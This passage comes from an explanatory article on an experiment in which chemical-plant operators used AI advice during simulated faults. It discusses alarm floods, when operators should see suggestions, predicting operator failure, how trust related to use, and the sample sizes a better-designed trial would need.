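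In the third scenario, an alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of them focused on it exclusively. If people do not follow a supervisor's clear instruction in an alarm flood, a graph path is unlikely to hold their attention unless the other alarms are also suppressed.

Based on these observations, Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators see the AI's suggestions only if they can't resolve the problem themselves and ask for them. This could protect their understanding of the plant, but it would also give up much of the three-minute head start, the clearest benefit in the experiment. A compromise would be to alert operators immediately that something is wrong and where, and to show the recommended steps only when they ask.

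Software might also judge when an operator needs help. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model on the simulator's records, such as process readings, alarms and displays opened. In the alarm flood, it identified with 95.8% accuracy which participants would fail, often well before they did. The researchers decided which of the model's internal states meant "failure" by comparing them with the same participants' results, and they do not report a test on new participants, so the accuracy is likely to be lower for other operators.

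It is unclear whether experience makes people more or less willing to take the advice. Among six members of the AI group whom Abbas and colleagues studied closely, those more familiar with the industry preferred the procedures and the least familiar preferred the AI, but that comparison has only one person at each end. Across the whole group, people who were more familiar with control rooms rated the AI as more helpful and used it more. The experiment had hardly any veterans, so it did not test Ashcraft's expectation that AI advisers will help newcomers more than veterans.

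### What the experiment can't show about explanations

The AI group rated how explainable and helpful the advice was and how much they trusted it. Abbas and colleagues report that people who found the advice more explainable also showed better awareness of the situation. Everyone in the group saw the same kind of suggestion box, so this finding compares people's opinions of one explanation, not people with and without an explanation. The researchers examined dozens of pairs of measures and reported correlations of at least 0.4, a level barely distinguishable from chance in a group of about 25 people. They do not list this link among those that survived a correction for the number of comparisons.

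One link that did hold up was that people who reacted faster trusted the AI more. They rated their trust after all three scenarios, so they may have trusted the AI because its advice had worked. Trust also did not always go with use. One participant ignored the AI, relied on the on-screen procedures and failed, yet gave the AI a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed its advice and recovered quickly. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant believed the advice would have led to a better outcome.

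The experiment also could not measure overreliance, because none of the scenarios was designed to give participants advice that stayed wrong. When the aid revised its diagnosis, its suggestion changed within seconds. In the chocolate experiments, errors rose sharply when the AI marked the wrong place, but the formaldehyde experiment has no comparable result. The lower awareness scores are a reason to worry about wrong advice, since people who can't predict the effect of an action are less likely to notice that the action was wrong.

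Isolating the effect of a graph-based explanation would require at least one more group, which would get the same warning and recommended steps at the same moment, but without the reason. Another group could see the path through the influence diagram, from the failed nitrogen control to the low flow, the falling pressure and the damaged tank. Each group should also face some faults for which the advice and its path are wrong, and the researchers should score those separately.

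Such a trial would need more people than this one. With 23 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The three-minute gain from the advice was bigger than that, but the gain from adding a reason to it would probably be much smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people in each group. Few companies could spare that many operators, so each person would have to work both with and without the reason, on different faults and in an order that varied between people.
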